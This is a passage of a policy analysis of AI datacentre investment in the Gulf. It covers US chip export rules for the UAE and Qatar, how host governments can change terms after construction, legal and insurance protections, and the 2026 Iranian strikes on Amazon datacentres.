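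The delay had several causes, according to Just Security. The Commerce Department reportedly held back approvals until the UAE made progress on its promised investments in America. The State Department hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, which may have reflected G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei. Members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relations with China. Because licences had become a bargaining tool, investors couldn't count on receiving them by a particular date.

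### What the July 2026 rule changed

The largest change came on 10 July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5. This gave Emirati buyers easier access to many kinds of American technology, including some military and space equipment. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* describes the change as wider access to exceptions from licensing, with a separate arrangement for advanced computing. Several reports described it as the end of licensing for the UAE, which overstates what the text does.

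For AI chips, the licence requirement remains, but it does not apply to buyers on an approved list. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who is on it:

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for AI chips | End of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | No date |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Not needed | 6 April 2027 |
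| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Not needed | No date |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | – |
| All other companies | Needed | – |

State-owned companies do not count as government agencies. The final recipient of the chips and all their end users must be on the list, so G42 could not import chips for an unlisted company to use as its own. The rule is less clear about tenants that only rent computing time. Anthropic, one of the few companies that could fill a very large site, is not listed.

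Other companies can ask to join. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role. This makes approval faster but leaves fewer people to raise objections.

The expiry date of G42 and Core42's approval may matter more to Abu Dhabi than the move to A:5. The approval lasts only 270 days unless BIS extends it. According to the rule's introduction, the two companies will have to apply to keep their status if they have not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The term "U.S. companies" is undefined. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

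Only the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were close to opening in December 2026, so most of the chips for the full gigawatt will probably ship after G42's approval expires. Epoch AI expects G42 to own the chips, in which case it may need a new approval before the next buildings are ready. OpenAI or Oracle could take delivery instead, because their approvals have no end date, but they would have to pay for the chips or arrange for someone else to pay.

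Becoming an American company would solve one problem for G42, the UAE's leading AI company, but the US government could then give it orders, as it can with Microsoft. If Trump's tax became law, G42 might also have to pay it when building in the UAE.

### Qatar's allowance and the terms for other hosts

The United States treated Qatar differently from the UAE. On 23 November 2026, it agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can receive up to 100,000 of the chips, and the other 200,000 are for American-operated datacentres in Qatar.

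At 2 kilowatts per chip, the full allowance would be enough to fill about 600 megawatts of datacentre capacity, of which QAI would have 200. The allowance is an upper limit on what Qatar may import, and no customer has promised to use that much. The deal includes rules on physical and remote access and requires operators to check who their customers are. BIS will monitor compliance.

A week later, Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) adds these to Qatar's allowance, although the allowance is a government promise of permission to buy chips and Nvidia's figure is the number that companies in Israel intend to install.

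In July, Just Security predicted that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would ask for the same status as the UAE. By early December none of them had received it. Saudi Arabia still needed licences, and Qatar had a numerical limit with security conditions. The July rule therefore looks more like a favour to one country than a new policy for the region.

### The argument over the July rule

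BIS justified the rule mainly by the UAE's value as an ally, citing close military ties, Emirati help in the war with Iran and the UAE's position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also noted the new revenue for American companies. Critics say Washington got little in return for such a large concession. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia.

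Supporters can answer that the UAE had already earned better treatment during the war, and that allies do not bargain over every favour. This is a good reason to reward the UAE, but a weaker reason to give G42 chips without licence conditions. Washington could have given the UAE a large quota and kept the conditions, as it later did with Qatar.

The Gulf has money to invest and can supply power while American projects wait for grid connections. BIS values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That probably includes money the UAE has only promised, because in March 2025 it pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years. Critics can point out that GovAI found building in the UAE costs about as much as building in America, and that important datacentres there would be within reach of Iranian missiles. The best reply is that speed matters more than cost while computing power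 is scarce. That argument was more convincing before the war slowed construction and before chip prices began to fall in November.

**Spreading American technology.** Supporters argue that a country refused American chips will buy Chinese ones and build its software around them. G42's reported ties to Huawei make this plausible. But China was short of advanced chips in July 2026 and could hardly have filled a gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, so Washington was in a strong position to ask for more. Supporters might respond that this advantage will shrink as Chinese production grows, and that customers rarely change systems once they have trained staff and written software for them. Both sides can accept that reasoning and still disagree about the conditions of sale.

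**Oversight.** Critics' main security objection is that export licences had given Washington information about the sites, legal power over them and a way to limit remote use by Chinese companies. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 benefits directly from the rule, but there is some support for his view in the text. Under the Federal Register notice, approved buyers must still obey separate controls on forbidden uses and users.

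The November rule strengthened the supporters' case by adding another control, which covers large-scale remote use by Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Critics can reply that a ban is hard to enforce without the regular reports that a licence requires. Washington would have more power to demand such reports if G42 became an American company, but it allowed the licence-free shipments without waiting for that change.

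**Financial ties.** Before the November 2025 approvals, the UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. MGX also used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a Trump-linked company, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule.

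The timing does not prove that these payments influenced the decisions. The administration also had ordinary reasons to favour the UAE, and it has approved chips for countries and companies without such ties. The sentence about MGX is harder to explain, because BIS promised one investment company favourable treatment without putting it on the approved list or giving a reason. Even if the payments had no effect, they give a later administration a reason to reopen the decision.

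**Ease of reversal.** BIS was able to put the July rule into force four days before publishing it because export rules of this kind are exempt from the usual public notice and comment. A future administration could cancel it just as quickly. Just Security considers the rule vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington or a shift in relations with the Gulf. Supporters can treat the ease of reversal as a safeguard, since the United States could stop further shipments if the UAE broke its promises, but it is a serious risk for an investor who needs fifteen years to pay off a building.

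American companies with datacentres in the UAE would have strong reasons to oppose a reversal. Their opposition could matter, because protests from industry and allied governments helped bring down the AI Diffusion Rule. But they might win protection that doesn't extend to G42. When Washington tightened the rules for Malaysia, it exempted American buyers but required Malaysian companies to apply for licences.

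## How a host government can change the terms after construction

Before it builds, a company can make governments compete for its datacentre. Afterwards it can't move the building, and the host government has less reason to be generous. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that the government first offers incentives because the investor could go elsewhere. Once the investor has spent its money, the government can demand anything from higher taxes to ownership of the whole business. It will be more tempted to do so if the investment turns out to be much more profitable than expected.

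The theory fitted the mines and oil fields that governments seized in the 1970s, though the outcome still depended on the investor's preparations. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment because it had built up allies in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and at first received nothing.

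The theory fitted factories less well. In India between 1973 and 1985, foreign companies with advanced technology and large investments were better at keeping their original terms. Foreign carmakers in Mexico gained bargaining power after they arrived, because local suppliers came to depend on them and the government wanted their next technology.

### How well the theory fits a datacentre

A datacentre is like a mine in that its building and power equipment can't be moved. But it is also like a car factory, because most of the money goes into IT equipment that the owner must soon replace, and only foreign companies can supply the best of it.

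The tax a host can impose without driving the owner out therefore falls as the chips age and rises again once the owner replaces them. Suppose the 100-megawatt example site sells 70 percent of its chip-hours at $4. After variable costs it has $1.13 billion a year left, and its fixed costs are $1 billion. Just after the owner has bought the chips, the host could take more than $800 million a year in new taxes and the owner would still lose less by staying open than by closing. Four years later the owner must decide whether to buy new chips. The building is already paid for, so the site has to cover only the other $920 million of its yearly fixed costs. New taxes of more than about $210 million a year would make the new chips a bad investment, and the building would end up empty.

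A government that needs money quickly may do it anyway, especially when chip rents are high. At the B200 price of $9.52 an hour, the same site would make a profit of $1.8 billion a year.

The theory applies differently in Abu Dhabi because state-controlled companies own the building, and the UAE gains nothing by threatening property it already owns. The foreign company that relies on the computing is the one at risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over American decisions in a diplomatic dispute if too much of the US AI industry depended on their sites. Stargate UAE's one gigawatt is probably not enough for that. OpenAI and Nvidia plan at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, so OpenAI could lose Stargate UAE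 and keep most of its computing. Five gigawatts in one country would create a more serious dependence.

The host depends on its suppliers too. A Microsoft executive told visiting American researchers that the company could "lock" the UAE into American technology, because changing cloud systems is expensive. Their report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, is somewhat sceptical of this claim. Large AI companies have enough engineers to work with several kinds of chip, and G42 wants to hide the differences between chips from its customers. But G42's alternative suppliers, Cerebras and Qualcomm, also need US permission to export, so using them would reduce its dependence on Nvidia more than on the US government.

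### The host's levers

Few governments have used these powers against a finished AI datacentre, so most of the evidence comes from older industries. Many of the cases below appear in *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a guide for investors by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that handles disputes with governments.

| Lever | Closest documented case | Effect on finished projects |
|---|---|---|
| Less financial support | Italy cut guaranteed solar prices by 17 to 25 percent in 2013 and 2014 | Direct |
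| Higher electricity prices | Malaysia raised its base tariff by 14 percent in 2025 | Direct |
| Ownership and local-partner rules | The UAE and Saudi Arabia limit foreign ownership of some companies and land | Mostly at entry |
| Data and cloud rules | South Korea's security rules keep foreign cloud companies out of some work | Loss of customers |
| Orders for data or priority computing | No public case at a large AI datacentre | Unknown |
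| Limits on grid power | Ireland stopped new datacentre connections around Dublin in 2021 | Blocks expansion |
| Moratorium on building | Singapore, from 2019 | Blocks expansion |
| Seizure | Chile's copper mines, 1971 | Total loss |

**Taxes and subsidies.** Solar farms, like datacentres, cost a lot to build and little to run. In 2007 Spain promised solar and wind producers a fixed price for the life of their plants, and foreigners invested an estimated €13 billion. After the financial crisis the government couldn't afford the promise, and between 2010 and 2014 it replaced the scheme with much less generous payments. If the example site lost 17 percent of its revenue, the size of Italy's smallest cut, its yearly profit of $134 million would become a loss of about $75 million.

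Governments often exempt existing projects from new terms. Illinois, for example, announced a two-year suspension of its datacentre tax incentives from July 2026, but only for new developments. Such a change can still affect an older site if it applies to the next set of chips installed there.

**Power, water and moratoriums.** The bans on new datacentres in Dublin and Singapore left existing ones alone and probably made them more valuable by blocking new competitors. Such bans are a greater risk to a developer that builds in stages. A company with 200 megawatts running and plans for another 800 could keep what it has built but be unable to build the rest. Ireland lifted its ban in December 2025, but a new datacentre there must now have generators or batteries that match the capacity of its grid connection and, within six years, get 80 percent of its electricity from renewable sources. Limits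 on water could also stop an existing site if it relies on evaporative cooling.

**Ownership rules.** Foreign developers in the Gulf often have the right to use land for a fixed period instead of owning it, according to Covington's *Tips for US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025). The UAE allows full foreign ownership of companies in its free zones, and many investors set up their holding companies there. A government could require a larger local ownership share before renewing a permit or lease, which would attract less attention than seizing the site.

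**Data rules.** A law that keeps data inside the country can help a local datacentre by preventing customers from moving their data abroad. It can hurt a site built to serve many countries, because other governments can pass the same law. Storing data in the country may also stop being enough. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IBM* (2026), discussion at a 2026 IBM event had moved on to who controls the operations and encryption keys. IBM sells products for this purpose.

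**Orders for data or computing.** Brookings notes that host governments may have legal power to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. Microsoft's agreement with G42 reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires it to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces. But a contract between two companies can't cancel a government's legal powers. The UAE's record gives some cause for concern. CSIS cites reports that DarkMatter, a state-controlled company, hacked and monitored journalists and activists, and that much of the company became part of G42 after a scandal in 2019.

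A host government that seized a datacentre would get chips that could run for years without their maker's help, but it would lose its foreign operators and its access to the next generation of chips. Seizure therefore makes sense only for a government that has already given up on its relationship with foreign suppliers, or that badly needs the computing power in an emergency.

### Elections, rulers and local opposition

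In Malaysia, terms would usually change because the government changed. The country changed prime minister four times between 2018 and 2022. The government that came in with the first change suspended the East Coast Rail Link, a Chinese-built railway already under construction. Work resumed in 2019 after the Chinese side agreed to cut the price by about a third. The builder kept its contract on far worse terms, which is close to what Vernon predicted.

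Gulf rulers don't face elections of that kind, and they can approve large projects quickly. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) counts this speed as a strength but notes that dependence on a few officials and royals can also produce "sudden reversals in policies". Institutions can change quickly too. ADQ, an Abu Dhabi state investor, formed a partnership in March 2025 to build power supplies for American datacentres, and by April 2026 the emirate had merged ADQ into a new fund. Nothing suggests that this harmed the partners. But one man is both the UAE's national security adviser and in control of G42, so a succession or his loss of favour could affect the developer, its investors and its security arrangements at the same time.

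Local opposition to datacentres is strongest in the United States. Opponents there blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to a count that Quinn Emanuel cites. In Virginia, courts cancelled the approvals for a 37-building campus. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reports a poll in which opposition to local datacentres rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. This opposition strengthens the Gulf states' bargaining position before construction, because American companies have fewer alternatives at home.

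Gulf residents have less freedom to protest, so the lack of visible opposition there is weak evidence of how people would react to water shortages or higher electricity bills. Investors therefore get less warning of public opposition in the Gulf than in Virginia.

### The UAE between Washington and Beijing

A host can also change the terms by changing its foreign partners. The UAE is the most important case because it wants American chips but China is its largest trading partner. Non-oil trade between the UAE and China was worth $82 billion in 2023, 34 percent more than in 2021.

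G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) repeats an allegation that G42 provided Huawei with technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. G42 changed course under American pressure. A G42 representative told CSIS researchers that the company had sold its stakes in November 2023 in ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. G42 also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42.

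Removing hardware is better evidence of a real break than selling shares. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company overseen by the same national security adviser. If so, the UAE moved the shares from one part of the state to another. CSIS also points out that Lunate offers a fund of Chinese shares with more than a quarter of its money in Alibaba, but this is weak evidence because owning Alibaba shares does not give Alibaba access to chips.

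Telecoms are a less clear case, because the state-owned company e& works with both Huawei and Microsoft. e& also used to own 40 percent of G42's subsidiary Khazna, but it seems to have sold its share, since by April 2026 Alexander named only G42 and MGX as Khazna's owners.

A senior UAE official told the researchers in late 2024 that the country had to separate from China in sensitive technology: "in that isolated part of our economy, it must be done". A government strategist called a complete break with China "anathema". The Emirati embassy helped to arrange the visit, so officials had good reason to tell American visitors what they wanted to hear. The strategist's remark is more convincing because it was less welcome. The two remarks are compatible if the UAE means to separate its AI industry from China and keep all its other ties.

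Later events fit that reading. Adamson (2025), one of the CSIS researchers, reports in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* that 140 senior Emirati officials visited China in February 2025 to discuss investment, including in new technologies. Adamson suggests that the UAE may be preparing for a future in which China has the better technology and the UAE sides with China. That goes further than the evidence, since a country can want Chinese investment without wanting Chinese chips. The war with Iran then brought the UAE closer to Washington.

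Emirati officials repeatedly told the researchers that they were separating from China because they believed American technology was ahead. Their choice could change if China caught up in chips as well as models, or if the United States became too unreliable a supplier. Huawei was already using slow American licensing as a sales argument in 2024. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* still describes China as a viable alternative for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but China's chip shortage makes that doubtful for a very large site. For the next few years, a gradual return of Chinese partners in peripheral parts of the industry seems more likely than a complete switch.

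Aligning with the United States also has commercial disadvantages for the host. A G42 executive said that security rules had made the company's costs "too high" and that it was losing customers to competitors with looser rules.

### Investment treaties

An investment treaty lets a foreign company bring a claim against the host state before an international tribunal instead of the state's own courts. Quinn Emanuel counts at least 2,608 such agreements in force. The company must show that it comes from a country with a suitable treaty and that the treaty covers its investment, which may be shares, a loan, a lease or a permit. It must also prove that the state broke a promise in the treaty, for example by taking property without compensation or by treating the investor unfairly. If the company wins, the tribunal normally awards money rather than ordering the state to restore a permit or reconnect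 the power.

As of 2025 the United States had no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Malaysia, so American companies investing there directly had no such treaty to rely on in a dispute with the host government. They could invest through a subsidiary in a country that did have one, such as Britain for the UAE, but only before a dispute was foreseeable. As an Emirati company, G42 cannot use such a treaty against its own government.

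Nobody has tested these treaties on an AI datacentre, but there are many cases from energy:

- **Spain** faced more than fifty claims over its solar and wind reforms and lost most of those decided. Investors did best when they had a promise about their own plant. Those who had relied only on a general law were more likely to lose.
- **Germany** closed its nuclear plants early after 2011. The Swedish company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion, and Germany paid €1.425 billion in a settlement ten years after the decision.
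- **Canada** had to pay 25.2 million Canadian dollars after Ontario stopped offshore wind projects and left one developer, Windstream, with a contract it could not use.
- **Peru** cancelled a silver project after local protests, and a tribunal ruled that this amounted to taking the investor's property.

A datacentre owner would therefore want any government promise about tax or power to be in writing and to name its site. Changes made on security grounds are harder to challenge, because many treaties let a state protect its essential security and some let the state judge what that requires. Huawei has brought a claim against Sweden for excluding its equipment from the country's 5G network. The case was still undecided in mid-2026, and its outcome may show how far states can rely on security arguments.

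A study by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, found that states paid or settled about 90 percent of the awards whose outcome was known. But Spain's unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in a single year. If a state doesn't pay, the claimant can try to seize its commercial property abroad, though not its embassies or other official property. Arbitration and enforcement take years, and by then the disputed chips would be nearly worthless.

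### Contracts that freeze the law

A developer can ask the host government for a stabilisation clause. Under one version, the laws in force on the day of signing continue to apply to the project. Another lets the law change but requires the government to compensate the company for the cost. These clauses can cover taxes, power prices and permits. Under some treaties, a government that breaches such a contract also breaches the treaty.

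Oil companies have gone to arbitration over governments' promises not to cancel their contracts, including in the Gulf. In 1977 Kuwait nationalised the concession of Aminoil, an American company, although the contract included the ruler's promise not to cancel it. A tribunal decided in 1982 that the promise was not specific enough to rule out nationalisation for the concession's full sixty years. Aminoil received compensation but did not get its oil field back.

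A clause also depends on the government's willingness to honour it. Terms that still look fair after a boom may last longer than terms that only forbid change. Pillsbury's *Protecting International Energy Investments* discusses taxes that rise with profits, which give the host a share of unexpected gains and less reason to reopen the deal.

Contracts with state-owned landlords need particular care. A force majeure clause excuses a party from duties that an event outside its control prevents it from performing. If the clause covers government orders, a state-owned landlord might escape its obligations because of an order from its own owner. Lawyers have been looking at these clauses more closely in Middle Eastern datacentre deals, mainly because of the Iran war, according to Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals*.

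### Political-risk insurance

Political-risk insurance pays an investor or lender after certain government acts. A typical policy covers seizure of the property and rules that stop the investor from taking money out of the country. Some policies also cover a government's refusal to pay an arbitration award. Investors usually need separate cover for violence, which has become a problem for Gulf datacentres. State agencies, the World Bank Group and private companies sell political-risk insurance.

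Insurers do pay claims, though not always willingly. OPIC, then the US government's insurer, refused to pay Anaconda's claim over its Chilean mines until arbitrators ruled for the company in 1975. Ordinary policies protect much less against a general tax rise, a higher electricity tariff or a ban on expansion, which are the more likely risks for a datacentre. Few insurers could cover much of the cost of a 1-gigawatt site. Cover from a state insurer or the World Bank Group may also discourage interference, because a host that mistreats the project would then have a dispute with another government or an important lender.

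### Data embassies

A data embassy is a datacentre in one country that operates under the law of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a datacentre in Luxembourg, which local authorities may not enter or search without Estonia's consent. The arrangement has worked so far, but it is an easy test because the two countries are friendly EU members and the data are backup files.

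Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar on a commercial scale. Its draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would create three kinds of site, as described in DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) and TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law*:

| Type of hub | Who runs it | Legal control |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | That government |
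| Extended | An outside company | Shared oversight |
| Virtual | A provider that the Saudi regulator approves | The customer's home country |

An AI company such as OpenAI would probably need the third type, since it isn't a government. The law was still a draft in June 2026, more than a year after the consultation closed, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). Oracle already offers "digital embassies" in the region, according to Nagraj's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), but a company can't give its customers immunity from local law unless the host government agrees.

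Even a full data embassy would protect against only some of the host's powers. It could stop a local court from ordering the operator to hand over files, but the government could still raise electricity prices or refuse permission to expand. The police could also still enter if the government broke the agreement. Saudi Arabia could repeal its law more easily than it could leave a treaty with another state.

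Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that some analysts expected the Saudi law to help the kingdom obtain restricted American chips. That seems unlikely, because US export rules apply to the chips whichever country's law governs the data. If an American company ran the data embassy, a customer trying to keep its files from the Saudi government might still have to worry about the US government, because of the data laws that Richardson and colleagues describe.

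## What war does to datacentres and their economics

Treaties and data embassies can protect a datacentre from its host government, but not from another country's missiles. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces, and within days it had damaged three Amazon datacentres.

### The attacks on Amazon

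On 1 March, Amazon reported that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one of its UAE datacentres, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The next day it confirmed that drones had struck two sites in the UAE and that another had come down near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* describes more than an inch of water in one datacentre and the loss of over a dozen server racks. Amazon evacuated its staff.

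The March strikes disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. Zones are separately powered datacentre sites that back each other up. Rented servers, file storage and databases failed for many customers, and only storage had begun to improve by 3 March. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists three of the UAE's largest banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem among those affected.

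On 23 March Amazon told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted its service in Bahrain again, without saying whether a drone had hit the site (Bensinger, 2026). On 1 April a drone attack started a fire at a site there that the Bahraini telecoms company Batelco runs for Amazon, according to Network World's *Amazon Middle East datacenter suffers second drone hit* (2026). By the end of April, 31 Amazon services in the two countries still had problems. Amazon stopped billing customers there and said that repairs would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). It had already waived an estimated $150 million of charges for March.

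The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed in July. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main datacentre infrastructure in Bahrain. Amazon, Bahrain and the United States did not confirm this at the time, according to BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure*. *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Bloomberg later found damage at two sites in satellite images, which did not show how severe it was. Missiles therefore probably hit the sites, but only the Revolutionary Guard has claimed that the sites were destroyed. Customers would have noticed little difference, because Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline.

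On 15 September, six and a half months into the disruption, Amazon announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain and was still trying to restore two other sites in the UAE (Geo News (2026), *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. At last report, Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment and had promised an update "in the coming months", but had given no reopening date (Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

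Iran has threatened Stargate UAE but is not known to have hit it. In April its armed forces published a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war, according to The Straits Times.

Amazon's sites were mainly ordinary cloud datacentres. A strike on an AI datacentre would probably destroy less irreplaceable data, because a developer can keep copies of its model weights in other countries and save a training run's progress every few hours. The equipment would be a much bigger loss, since each 100-megawatt building of Stargate UAE is worth about $3.8 billion, including its chips.

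### Why the backup sites failed too

Cloud companies keep spare capacity in separate zones because most failures, such as a fire or a broken transformer, affect one site at a time. If each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail in the same year is 0.03 percent. In a war, failures are not independent, because an attacker can hit several zones on the same night.

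Amazon's zones are far enough apart to survive a local accident, but they all lie within 100 kilometres of each other to keep the connections between them fast. That distance is small compared with the range of a drone that can fly from Iran. If two zones fail, the third may lack the capacity to take over all the work, as the computing professor Mike Chapple warned in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). In Bahrain, the damage affected several zones and exceeded what even Amazon's multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

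Backups in Europe or Asia would have survived, but data laws barred some banks, hospitals and government agencies from storing their records abroad. They had to wait for the local sites to recover. Christian expects that governments may eventually have to allow foreign backups. A data embassy could achieve the same thing.

### Power, cables, ports and staff

A datacentre can also stop working even if nothing hits the building. AI chips have to shut down within minutes if their cooling fails. Generators can keep the site running after an attack on the grid, but only while they have fuel. In 2019, drone strikes on two oil-processing plants disrupted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production, according to a CSIS article that warned of attacks on datacentres shortly before such attacks began. A few large power stations or substations could be a similar weak point for a gigawatt campus.

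Undersea cables are also vulnerable. In 2024 four cables in the Red Sea were cut, whether deliberately or by accident, disrupting about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. A training run could continue through such a cut because its chips mostly exchange data with each other. A site that runs AI models for users abroad would lose many of its customers until operators rerouted the traffic.

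The war also disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle construction materials. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some datacentre developers in the region changed their in-person work rules, and that one workforce analyst expects salaries to include hazard pay. The UAE's many foreign workers can also go home.

### Insurance and returns

Many commercial insurance policies exclude war, so an owner has to buy separate cover. After the fighting began, $100 million of cover in the Gulf cost $5 million, nineteen times as much as before, according to one estimate cited in the Carnegie study. If that is a yearly price, insuring a 100-megawatt site in full would cost about $190 million a year, more than the example site's annual profit of $134 million at $4 per chip-hour. Insurers also reduced the amount they would cover, so an owner may not be able to insure a whole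 site at any price.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran two war scenarios in their financial model, in which a UAE site is worth 3.5 percent more than an American one in peacetime:

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs other than IT | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | 0.5 percent | 1 percent |
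| Value of a UAE site compared with a US site | 1.7 percent lower | 7.8 percent lower |

In the long war, the UAE falls from first to sixth of the ten countries. The value lost compared with peacetime is about $520 million in the short war and $1.1 billion in the long one. Delay seems to account for about half of the loss in the long war, since a year's delay costs $543 million using the study's figures for the US. Twelve years of insurance at 1 percent would cost about $320 million in today's money, and the extra construction costs would add $230 million.

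The insurance assumption looks optimistic, because 0.5 to 1 percent is a tenth to a fifth of the wartime quote. A premium of 5 percent for all twelve years would cost about $1.6 billion before tax, or 16 percent of the site's value. Premiums should fall long before the twelve years are up if the fighting stops. But a 1 percent premium covers an insurer's losses only if the insurer expects to replace a site less than once a century. Companies opened 18 cloud regions in the Middle East between 2018 and March 2026, and attacks put two of them out of action in 2026 alone. Both belonged to Amazon, which the Revolutionary Guard said it attacked for supporting the American military, so other companies' risk may be lower. But the list of targets that the Guard published in March also included Oracle and Nvidia, which are partners in Stargate UAE.

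The scenarios also leave out damage to the site, customers who stay away and lenders who charge more. If the example site lost sales for six and a half months, as long as Amazon's customers went without normal service, it would forgo about $615 million. That is more than four years of profit, and it excludes the cost of replacing chips.

A Just Security article also concludes that a UAE site would probably be worth less than an American one, even under assumptions it calls "relatively conservative". The article shares two authors with the Carnegie study and uses the same short-war scenario, so it is not independent support.

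### Whether the war ended the Gulf's appeal

Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had sold themselves as safe havens. Just Security expects companies to be slow to invest while the war continues. But construction in the UAE has not stopped. Besides finishing the first two buildings of Stargate UAE, the developer Khazna was about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI datacentre in the emirate of Ajman in early December, Nagraj reported.

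The war seems to have delayed Stargate UAE's first phase by months, not years. Epoch AI used pre-war satellite images to forecast that the first 200 megawatts would be running by December 2026, but commissioning was only starting then. The delay is close to the six months in the short-war scenario. However, both buildings were partly built in November 2025, and stopping would have wasted the money spent on them. A project that began during the war could take much longer. The Ajman site is even weaker evidence, because it was already more than a year late and it is unclear how much of that delay the war caused.

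Decisions made after March are a better guide to whether companies still want to be there. In the autumn OpenAI signed agreements on energy, investment and public services in Abu Dhabi, according to Lee. These show that the relationship is healthy, but OpenAI can sell AI to a government and raise money from its funds without putting more datacentres in range of Iran. Washington's chip deals with the UAE and Qatar are also evidence of what governments want, not of tenants' commitment. A contract from Google or Microsoft for the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus would be much better evidence.

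Such a contract could still make economic sense. Even in the long war, the UAE's disadvantage of 7.8 percent is about what an American site would lose from opening seventeen months late. A company that can't get power in the United States until 2029 might prefer Abu Dhabi, provided it can tolerate losing the site. Losing it would be easier for a company with most of its computing elsewhere, such as OpenAI, than for an Emirati company with no alternative.

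### Hardening, air defence and spreading out

The guards, fences and cameras that ordinarily protect a datacentre cannot stop a missile. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that Emirati officials are therefore considering blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings, and extra power and cooling systems. The most sensitive data, including the military's, could be stored inside mountains. Reuters could not determine what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

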